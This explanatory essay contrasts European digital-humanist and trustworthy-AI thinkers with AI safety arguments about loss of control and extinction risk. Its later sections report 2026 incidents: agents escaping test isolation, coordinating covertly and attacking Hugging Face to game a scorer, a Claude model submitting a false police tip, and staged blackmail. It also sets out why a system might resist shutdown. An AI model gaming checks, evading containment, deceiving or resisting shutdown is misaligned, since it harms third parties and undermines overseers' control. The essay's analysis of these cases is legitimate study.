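# Europe's human-centric technology movements and catastrophic AI risk

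## Who are Europe's human-centric technology movements?

Europe's human-centric technology movements are a loose collection of academics, ethicists, government advisers and campaigners who hold that digital technology must serve people, democracy and fundamental rights. They mostly work on surveillance, discrimination by software and the power of a few large technology companies. In recent years they have also had to respond to AI safety researchers, who argue that people could lose control of advanced AI and that the result could be mass death or human extinction. Many people in the movements distrust this warning, for different reasons.

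The movements have four main strands. The digital humanists, centred on Vienna and Munich, are mostly university computer scientists and philosophers. The trustworthy-AI community grew up around an expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018. A circle of digital ethicists has formed around the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. Digital-rights organisations, among them AlgorithmWatch in Berlin and the Brussels network EDRi, investigate, campaign and lobby. Some people belong to more than one strand. Floridi sat on the Commission's expert group, as did Fanny Hidvégi of the digital-rights organisation Access Now.

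### Campaigners and digital ethicists

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the oldest of these bodies. Civil-liberties groups from several countries founded it in 2002, and it is now a network of several dozen organisations that campaign for privacy and free expression online and against mass surveillance. AlgorithmWatch began in the mid-2010s with a narrower focus on automated decision-making, in which software ranks, scores or selects people, for instance to detect welfare fraud or sift job applications. *Automating Society* (2019), one of its reports, catalogues such systems in twelve EU countries. Both organisations normally treat risk as harm that an agency or company is already doing to identifiable people, and that a court or parliament could stop.

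Floridi's strand began inside the European Commission. In February 2012 DG Connect, the Commission's directorate for digital policy, launched a project on how constant connection changes concepts such as privacy and responsibility. According to *The ONLIFE Initiative*, an account in the journal *TATuP*, the project started with the Commission official Nicole Dewandre, and Floridi chaired it. "Onlife" is Floridi's word for a life in which online and offline have merged. The group's fifteen scholars came from fields as different as law and neuroscience. Floridi (2015) writes in *The Onlife Manifesto* that the group released its joint text on 8 February 2013 at a DG Connect event in Brussels.

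The Onlife Initiative's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015) argues that digital artefacts, taken together, have already escaped human control, and that this loss "is not necessarily dramatic". It holds that compulsive attempts to regain control would fail. Drawing on a distinction made by the economist Friedrich Hayek, it says people should learn which parts of the digital world behave like an evolving natural environment and which parts they can still plan. The manifesto is describing the sum of networks, devices and data flows rather than a single machine pursuing its own aims, so its "loss of control" is quite different from what AI safety researchers now mean by the term. It proposes correspondingly mild policies that would spread responsibility more fairly among states, companies and citizens, and protect people's attention, which it says should no more be bought and sold than bodily organs.

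Floridi later chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a project that in 2018 proposed five principles for AI: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and that somebody is accountable for what it does. Four of the five principles soon reappeared in official EU guidance, some under plainer names.

### The expert group and "trustworthy AI"

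The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018 that promised more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Two months later it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), under Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, and asked for two documents: ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and policy recommendations for governments. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The 52 members came from 28 countries and from companies, universities and civil society, and 44% were women. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member and that Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin had advised the group.

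Governments, companies and research institutes had already issued many ethical principles for AI by then. Smuha says the group was assigned to turn such principles into practical guidance, so that a developer told to respect human autonomy would know what to do. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It released the final version on 8 April 2019, after the group's members had disagreed over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

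"Trustworthy AI" in that final text has three components. The people and processes behind an AI system must be lawful, which means that they comply with the applicable rules; ethical, which means that they adhere to ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and socially, because AI can cause harm that its makers never intended. The group then set out four ethical principles, drawing on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements. In outline, following the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are:

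1. **Human agency and oversight.** AI should help people make informed decisions, and people must be able to oversee it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** A system should resist attack, work accurately and reproducibly, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Developers should protect personal data, look after its quality and integrity, and control who has access to it.
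4. **Transparency.** Others should be able to trace how a system reached a decision, and people should know when they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those whom the systems affect.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** AI should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and its makers should consider its effects on society and on other living things.
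7. **Accountability.** Auditors should be able to examine algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm should be able to obtain redress.

A third chapter turns the requirements into a list of questions for developers, which the group tested with users and reissued in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist. None of this is binding. Smuha explains the checklist partly as a defence against empty public relations, since a company can easily endorse a principle but has to at least look at its own product to answer specific questions.

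The guidelines go beyond privacy and bias, closing with examples of benefits and of critical concerns, including AI that hides what it is, the tracking of individuals, and lethal autonomous weapons. The first two requirements come closest to what AI safety researchers work on. In the Commission's summary, though, robustness mostly means that a system withstands hackers, gives accurate answers and has a fallback if it fails. No separate requirement covers a system that pursues the wrong goal extremely well.

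The research networks CLAIRE and ELLIS are at the edge of this community. AI researchers launched both in 2018, mainly because they feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. CLAIRE's founders wanted excellence in every branch of AI with a "human-centred focus", while ELLIS concentrates on machine learning, in which systems learn from data. Both campaign for stronger European AI research rather than for limits on technology.

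### The Vienna Manifesto

On 4 and 5 April 2019, the informatics faculty of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, held a workshop on digital humanism with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) and the city's department for economic affairs. It ended three days before the expert group released its guidelines. Over 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society took part, with twelve invited speakers, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. Participants discussed a proposal for a manifesto in the closing session and finished the manifesto together online over the following weeks.

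TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (May 2019) lists 32 authors, starting with Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist at the university. Eight worked at TU Wien and five at American institutions, including the computer scientists Edward Lee of Berkeley and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, also contributed. Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig, who helped write this founding text too, came from the WWTF, which soon became the movement's main research funder. More than 1,000 people have since signed the manifesto.

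The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web: "The system is failing". It warns that a few companies monopolise the Web, that social media spread extremist opinions and behaviour, that people in filter bubbles and echo chambers meet only the views they already hold, and that privacy is disappearing while digital surveillance spreads. Its broader thesis, which it calls co-evolution, is that people shape machines, machines change people and institutions in return, and no technology is neutral, because somebody's values and economic interests went into its design. The manifesto concludes that people can choose differently. It links the project to the Enlightenment and to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to put philosophy on a logical and empirical footing in the 1920s and 1930s.

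Eleven principles follow. Four are political demands: designers should build technology that promotes democracy and inclusion; privacy and free speech should be central; governments should make laws, after broad public debate, to ensure that software is fair, accurate, accountable and transparent; and regulators should act against technology monopolies. Most of the others concern universities, schools and professions, and call for research across disciplines, engineers who accept responsibility for what they build, and early teaching of informatics and its social effects. The principle that matters most for any comparison with AI safety is that decisions that can affect human rights must stay with accountable people, and that automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it".

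The manifesto uses the term "AI" once, in a sentence about how to educate engineers. It does not mention superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks), an AI system escaping its makers' control, human extinction, weapons or engineered diseases. It is a short text from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and could not cover everything. But the debate about superintelligence had been well under way since at least 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, so the manifesto's early date alone does not explain the omission.

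Later accounts of the movement have the same gap. Erich Prem, a Vienna philosopher who chairs the Digital Humanism Association, surveyed the field in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). His twenty current topics range from the automation of work to geopolitics but do not include loss of control over AI. Prem sums up the movement in five principles: digital technology changes people; it must protect people and the environment; it should strengthen democracy; society can shape it; and machines are not people. Under the last, he writes that digital humanists have no sympathy for the idea that a "super-AI" will one day supersede humanity, which they find improbable and alien to their values. The writers he cites for this idea, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, expect such a future and largely welcome it. AI safety researchers want to prevent it, so objecting to the two writers' enthusiasm does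 not yet answer them. The philosophical case that such a future is improbable comes largely from Julian Nida-Rümelin of Munich.

### From manifesto to research centre

Public money arrived quickly. The City of Vienna gave €320,000 to nine projects on digital humanism in 2019 and budgeted at least €500,000 for the next round, TU Wien Informatics reported. The WWTF followed with a larger programme. Its call for proposals, *Digital Humanism* (2020), offered at least €2.0 million in grants of €200,000 to €400,000 for projects of two to four years, and required applicants to bring computer scientists together with researchers from the humanities and social sciences. A 2022 call funded plans to introduce the movement's principles into Viennese companies and research organisations, and a second scientific round in 2023 distributed more than €1.5 million. One project from that round studied what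 citizens want from the algorithms that divide up participatory budgets, according to TU Wien Informatics. These sums are small for AI research, but large enough for a young academic in Vienna to build a career in digital humanism.

Politicians also adopted the phrase. Austria's 2020 coalition agreement mentions digital humanism, and on 30 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism. Vitt (2021), in *Digital Humanism*, reports that the three ministers condemned the use of digital technology for disinformation and asked for technology centred on people. The Czech minister, Jakub Kulhánek, said, "Technology should serve us and not the other way around." According to the Council of the European Union's *High-level workshop on "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), the three governments held a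 joint event on the subject in Brussels with the WWTF on 3 March 2022, while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act.

Meanwhile, the Vienna group was building up a curriculum. Its online lecture series began in 2020, and TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*, a page of the movement's milestones, also lists an open-access book in 2021, a summer school in 2022, a UNESCO Chair in 2023 and a doctoral college in 2024. Peter Knees and Julia Neidhardt, who share the UNESCO Chair, both helped write the manifesto. The first Digital Humanism Conference met in Vienna on 26–28 May 2025, and a second followed on 24–26 June 2026 under the motto "Orientation in turbulent times". The Austrian Computer Society's announcement, *Digital Humanism Conference 2026*, lists sessions on AI governance, platform power, digital labour, cybersecurity, young people and social media, and digital sovereignty, which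 is Europe's ability to run its digital affairs without depending on foreign companies.

At the opening of the 2026 conference, the organisers announced the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. The University of Vienna, TU Wien, the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and Central European University set it up together. According to Central European University (2026), the center's official founding date is 1 July 2026 and its work starts that autumn, with Knees as founding director and a ten-year financial plan already in place. Researchers stay at their own universities, while the center runs joint projects and advises policymakers. In the press release *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (APA-OTS, 2026), the organisers call for a strong European counter-voice at a time of rapid advances in AI and concentrated global power.

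The movement also lobbies. In *Digital Humanism*, a talk in Vienna on 6 July, George Metakides (2026) described an open letter against the loosening of EU digital law, which the group took to the European Parliament's petitions committee. The committee heard the case on 16 July 2025 and backed it unanimously. Metakides also listed the dangers he now sees: disinformation, manipulation by AI companions, biometric surveillance, growing inequality and the political power of large technology companies. AI is far more prominent in the talk than it was in 2019, but as a tool used by governments and companies. He said that AI is a human artefact, and that designers should prevent its harmful uses instead of treating them like volcanic eruptions.

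### What AI safety researchers mean by their terms

The digital humanists heard AI safety arguments early. Their lecture series included a talk by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known voices in AI safety, titled "How not to destroy the world with AI", according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Digital Humanism*. Russell and his colleagues rely on a few terms that the Vienna texts hardly use.

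*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers choose a measure of success instead of writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. A training process then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it scores well on that measure. If the measure differs from what the developers intended, the system learns to satisfy the measure. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded points, which a player earns by hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored 20 percent higher than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

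Here the two groups describe the same technology differently. At the 2026 Vienna conference, the keynote speaker Rumman Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argued that AI is neither a black box nor an act of God. APA-OTS quotes her as saying that it is code, which people write and can check and correct. She wanted to deny companies an excuse, and her organisation audits AI systems with the public. A safety researcher would accept her political argument but dispute her description of the engineering, because people write the training program and then have to test the resulting system to find out what it does.

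Alignment also leaves out many of the Vienna Manifesto's concerns. For example, a face-recognition system that does exactly what an interior ministry wants is aligned with the ministry but is still a surveillance tool.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The boat was harmless because anyone could stop the game. Safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to prevent people from stopping them. Being switched off would keep a system from reaching almost any goal, so avoiding shutdown can become a useful step towards that goal, even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious. People could also lose control without any resistance from the machines, if governments and companies handed over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. This second version is closer to the concerns of the Vienna Manifesto,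 which also calls for humans to keep making the decisions that matter.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm as severe as mass death or the collapse of societies. AI could cause such harm without escaping human control, for example if a terrorist group used an obedient system to design a pathogen. *Existential risk*, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, is narrower. It covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A disaster that killed a billion people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

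## Why do many of them doubt that an AI system could turn against people?

Many digital humanists rely on a philosophical argument from Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former German state minister for culture. He developed it with his wife, the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld, in a 2018 German book that appeared in English as *Digital Humanism* (2022). They hold that computers only simulate thinking, and so have no intentions and cannot decide to turn against anyone. Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum are just as sceptical, but for other reasons. Floridi accepts that machines act, and Dignum mainly asks who gave them the means to do so.

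Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld begin by comparing the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking and of Nick Bostrom to the old stories of the Golem, Frankenstein's creature and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play in which artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The resemblance proves little by itself, because an old story can still come true. But it shows that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have in mind a warning about machines with minds, since Čapek's robots revolt because they resent being slaves, and a machine without a mind could not feel resentment.

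### The case against machine minds

The two authors argue against two theses, which they call strong and weak AI. *Strong AI* is the thesis that there is no categorical difference between a computer's processes and human thought, so a suitable program would really think, decide and pursue goals. *Weak AI* is the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding, whether or not they actually think. The terms come from the American philosopher John Searle, who used "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

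In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin argues against strong AI with a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and an English rule book tells the person inside which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that a Chinese speaker outside thinks a native speaker wrote the answers. Yet the person in the room understands none of it, does not connect the characters with things in the world, and has no aim in the conversation. A computer also handles signs by their form, so its correct answers do not show that it understands them.

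Nida-Rümelin then adopts a more radical argument that Searle made in 1990. Physics can describe a computer completely as a sequence of electrical states, without symbols, grammar or algorithms. People assign symbols to the states and read the result as a calculation. On this view, a computer does not even follow rules, except as its users interpret it.

In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin describes people as beings who can believe, feel and act for reasons. A woman who keeps a promise because a friend is counting on her acts on a reason, while a program that produces the same behaviour only carries out a computation. In his view, people therefore author their own lives and are responsible for them, but software cannot be responsible for anything. He calls the opposite view animism, the habit of giving souls to inanimate objects, and sees it in users who treat ChatGPT as a well-meaning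 adviser. He also fears that people will come to see themselves as machines and stop feeling responsible.

Philosophers have argued over the Chinese Room for more than forty years. A common reply is that the person is only part of the room, and that the whole room, including the rule book, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still understand nothing. This dispute hardly matters to the question of danger, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The room could therefore do anything a Chinese speaker could do by writing letters, including ordering chemicals or blackmailing an official.

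Searle himself thought the argument did settle whether AI could be dangerous. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*, he dismissed the prospect of computers rising up to kill people, arguing that they have no motivation or agency. He had earlier compared a simulated mind to a simulated fire, which burns nothing down. The comparison doesn't hold for every simulation, since a program that simulates a chess player wins real games.

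To show that AI cannot become dangerous, a philosopher has to find a limit on what machines can *do*, and in Nida-Rümelin's work only the argument against weak AI attempts this. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can still see that this statement is true, so no machine can fully model the mind. Nida-Rümelin agrees, and adds that algorithms cannot in general write the proofs of higher logic. He also argues that genuine innovation would be impossible if people were deterministic machines, since someone could in principle foresee every new idea.

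Most logicians reject Lucas's inference. Gödel's statement is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could check the consistency of a system as complicated as a human brain. The mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. The remark about proofs is also too strong. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether a proof exists, but a program that searches systematically will eventually find any proof that does exist. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and AI systems have gone much further since. As for innovation, a deterministic process can still surprise everyone if nobody can learn its result without running it.

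Even if Lucas is right that no machine can reproduce the whole of human thought, a dangerous machine would need only part of it, such as skill in planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

### Floridi's agents without intelligence

Floridi avoids these difficulties because he does not tie acting to thinking. In 2004 he and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed that a system counts as an agent, even without consciousness, if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. They concluded that a program can be a source of good or evil, but that it makes no sense to hold it responsible, so responsibility stays with the people who make and use it.

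Floridi's 2023 article *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to complete a task successfully from the need to understand it, without making machines intelligent. He often uses the example of a dishwasher, which cleans plates without anything like a person's understanding of the task. It succeeds because engineers built a closed box suited to its simple movements. Floridi calls this enveloping, and he expects people to rearrange more and more of the world to suit their machines, until the machines' requirements shape how people live.

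He concludes from this that a machine uprising is wildly implausible, though not logically impossible. But his premises can also support a more worrying conclusion. If successful action does not require understanding, neither does successful harm, and a system that understands nothing cannot notice that it has gone too far. His best reason for calm is the envelope, since a dishwasher is harmless outside its box. That reason weakens as developers build systems that read ordinary web pages, write software and operate other people's computers, in places that nobody has rearranged for them.

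### Dignum: agents do not escape

Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden and a former member of the Commission's expert group, makes a less philosophical argument. She published *No, AI will not kill us all* on 12 September 2026, after journalists from at least five countries had asked her about AI "taking control". A system that hacks, gathers resources or improves itself needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, she argues, and people grant all of them. If an organisation gives broad permissions to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and then fails to supervise them, she considers that a failure of governance. "Agents do not escape," she writes. They pursue the goal that people gave them, and do so blindly if nobody set limits, much as King Midas got his wish and turned his food and his children to gold. She argues that societies can still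 limit how a powerful technology is used, just as they can enforce 30 km/h outside a school even though engineers can build cars that reach 300 km/h.

As well as rejecting published extinction probabilities, she disputes the evidence. Current systems have no will or intentions, she says, and no mechanism that could produce them. She argues that reports of models "scheming" (secretly working against their instructions) or resisting shutdown come from constructed tests in which the experimenters prompt the behaviour, so they see "a pattern in text, not a decision". She does think some accidents are realistic, such as a legitimate task running out of control, and cites the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes.

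This is closer to AI safety than its title suggests. Stuart Russell uses the same Midas story to explain why he is worried, and the flash crash was a brief loss of control in which no machine wanted anything. Dignum differs from him mainly in thinking that engineers have understood and addressed the problem of goals without limits for thirty years. Researchers in her own field, the study of systems of many autonomous programs, have worked on it since the 1990s, and her husband, Frank Dignum, started a series of workshops on agents and norms in 1996. But in much of that research, the designers write down the agent's norms and how it reasons about them. Developers train a language model instead, so they can state a limit without being sure that it will hold, and the model, unlike a car with a speed limiter, might look for a way around it.

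### What the AI safety argument needs

The argument that Bostrom set out in 2014, and that Russell and others have developed since, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build systems that are very good at finding actions that lead to a given result, in many kinds of situation.
2. A trained system may steer towards a different result from the one its developers wanted.
3. For almost any result, it helps to stay switched on, to acquire resources and to avoid interference.
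4. A capable enough system with enough access could do these things before people stopped it.

This argument does not require an AI system to be conscious, and Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would experience anything. Nor does it require a will in Nida-Rümelin's sense. Having a goal, in this argument, means continuing to steer towards an outcome when circumstances change, as a guided missile does when its target turns. Dignum objects that AI could enslave people only if it had goals of its own. But a goal that people supplied, or that training produced by accident, would be enough, just as a chess program can beat people by pursuing the aim its programmer gave it.

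If Nida-Rümelin's account of reasons is correct, it makes the problem harder. A person who sees that a plan will hurt somebody can stop for that reason. If a machine cannot act for reasons, it will hold back only as far as its developers managed to train it to.

A critic would do better to attack other steps in the argument. One possible objection is that machines that understand nothing will always fail in unfamiliar situations, and so will never be capable enough to evade people. This prediction has looked less likely each year as the systems have improved. A stronger objection is that trained systems may pursue a result only within a single task and have no lasting aim for which survival would be useful. An assistant that has no aims once its task ends has little reason to resist being switched off. Dignum's own point applies to access, since organisations can refuse to give a system the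 permissions that would make it dangerous. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on whether companies do refuse.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

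OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, which led to the attack. Its main purpose was apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical.

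In the Hugging Face incident, the developers wanted to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score and affected a company that had nothing to do with the test. Safety researchers will recognise the same problem from the AI that, in a boat-racing game, circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains how the company first treated the episode as a security problem and later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

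Wijk and his co-authors write of agents that "realized" things and expressed excitement, which Nida-Rümelin would call animism. One could instead say, in his terms, that the models generated text describing the attack as out of scope and then generated the commands that carried it out. Hugging Face was broken into under either description.

A good deal in the same record looks like the governance failure that Dignum describes. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One came in late May, when OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging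 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had also asked the models to hack, though not to hack this target.

However, Dignum's claim that people grant AI systems all their access does not fit this case well. OpenAI reports that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". People built those controls badly, but building weak controls is not the same as granting access. The remark about constructed tests is also too broad. OpenAI constructed the test, but nobody constructed or prompted the break-in, and the investigators had published their findings more than two weeks before Dignum's article appeared.

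The July agents were a long way from Bostrom's superintelligence. They wanted a score, in the thin sense of wanting that the safety argument uses. The attack subsided as their runs ended and as it yielded little that helped them trick the scorer. According to Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry (2026), the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they aimed their tricks at the automated scorer. The inquiry covered about a week of activity and left out both the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That seems a fair reading of what the agents did, though the week's evidence does not show a system with lasting aims or an interest in its own survival.

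Anthropic's disclosures are milder and more mixed. At the end of July the company said that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, which is again a human mistake about access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

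Most of the attention went to a case involving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. The police system marked it as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company said its instructions barred logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

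In Dignum's view, this is another Midas case, because people left out a limit. A safety researcher would ask how long the list of limits has to be, since no one would think of telling a human tester not to invent evidence in a murder case. Other cases in Anthropic's report do not fit Dignum's explanation, because Claude worked around restrictions that were already in place.

Dignum's argument is stronger when applied to staged experiments. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier built scenarios in which leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, with nobody outside the experiment at risk. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later traced the blackmail to its training material, and believes it originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This is close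 to Dignum's "pattern in text" and explains where the behaviour came from, but a model that learned blackmail from such text could still send a threatening email if somebody connected it to an email account.

Some European commentators now accept that people could lose control of AI without accepting that AI systems have minds. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026), a *Social Europe* essay, describes the July agents as organisation without consciousness. Fortunato argues that each decision to hand a task to an agent can be rational, but that together these decisions leave people with formal authority and little effective control. He also thinks EU law has the wrong focus because it assesses models one at a time, much as regulators examined individual banks before the financial crisis.

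### Metzinger's dissent

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind who taught for many years in Mainz and also sat on the expert group, takes both machine consciousness and long-term risk seriously. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention him only in a footnote, where they summarise his warning that an AI arms race could end in superintelligent software that leaves its computer and spreads around the world like an uncontrollable virus. The virus comparison suits the safety argument better than Čapek's play does, because a virus can kill people without having any intentions.

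In a 2017 thought experiment, which he did not offer as a forecast, Metzinger also imagined a superintelligence that knows human minds better than people do and wants only what is good for them. It concludes that conscious beings suffer more than they enjoy and would be better off not existing. The machine is dangerous without hostility or even badly chosen values, since it acts out of compassion.

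Metzinger's more practical worry is that machines themselves might suffer. In his theory, the self is a model that the brain builds of the organism and does not recognise as a model. He sees no reason in principle why engineers could not produce something similar in a computer, perhaps without noticing. Such a system might be able to suffer, and its owners could copy it a million times. In 2021 he therefore called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also write that if computers could feel, people would have to treat them with consideration and perhaps grant them rights, which would hold up technical progress. Metzinger thinks progress should wait, whereas they count this consequence against strong AI, although an inconvenient consequence does not make a thesis false.

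## How do they judge a risk that has no measurable probability?

Digital-rights organisations such as AlgorithmWatch, and scholars such as Virginia Dignum, mostly refuse to put a number on a risk whose probability cannot be measured. They begin with rights that a government may not trade away for some larger benefit, and with harms that courts, inquiries and journalists have already documented. Many AI safety researchers instead multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would harm, estimating the probability if nobody can measure it.

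The two groups also use the word "risk" differently. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) lists four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In her example of the last meaning, an AI model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. An insurer could check both numbers against its records, but no such records exist for human extinction.

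### Where the extinction percentages come from

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Other prominent researchers backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted one of them, Paul Christiano, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

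Published estimates vary widely. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. Answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk had the highest group median, 4.75%, while forecasters with strong track records had a median of 0.38%.

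Dignum's September essay on her blog, Thinking in Public, was partly a reply to such percentages. She argues that a probability estimate needs a model of the process, a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and data to check the estimate against. An estimate of the chance of dying in a plane crash has all three, because engineers know how aircraft fail and investigators have recorded a century of flights, but an estimate of the chance of extinction by AI has none. Dignum calls the percentages personal beliefs and adds that they usually come from people with a professional or commercial stake in the answer.

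She is right that nobody should read Hubinger's 10% like an accident statistic. But a missing reference class doesn't make an event unlikely, and there could never be a record of past human extinctions to count. Forecasters can instead divide the event into steps and look for evidence on each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021, multiplying six estimates, among them the chances that dangerous systems become feasible, that developers have strong reasons to build them, and that a failure grows until people lose power for good. His result was about 5% by 2070, and he called his numbers unstable. Lowering each of the six by a tenth of its value would bring the result under 3%, and raising each by a tenth would bring it to almost 9%. His method is still useful because people can use it to find which steps they disagree about. The escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment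 in July 2026, for example, is evidence on whether developers can contain their systems, but it is very little evidence on whether such a failure could become permanent.

Dignum does not always require a measured probability to take a risk seriously. She accepts that AI could lower the knowledge barrier to biological weapons and calls this danger "real and worth managing", although nobody has a data set of AI-assisted pandemics. She regards it as a risk of people misusing a tool, and thinks existing institutions know how to govern such risks.

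She contrasts the percentages with three scandals. In the Netherlands, an automated risk system wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, some lost their homes or their children, and the government resigned. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices by averaging people's incomes, and a Royal Commission found that it had caused serious harm, including deaths. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters because it trusted faulty accounting software. These cases support her view that officials cause great harm when they rely on software without checking it. But the software was fairly simple, so the cases are weak evidence of what far more capable systems might do.

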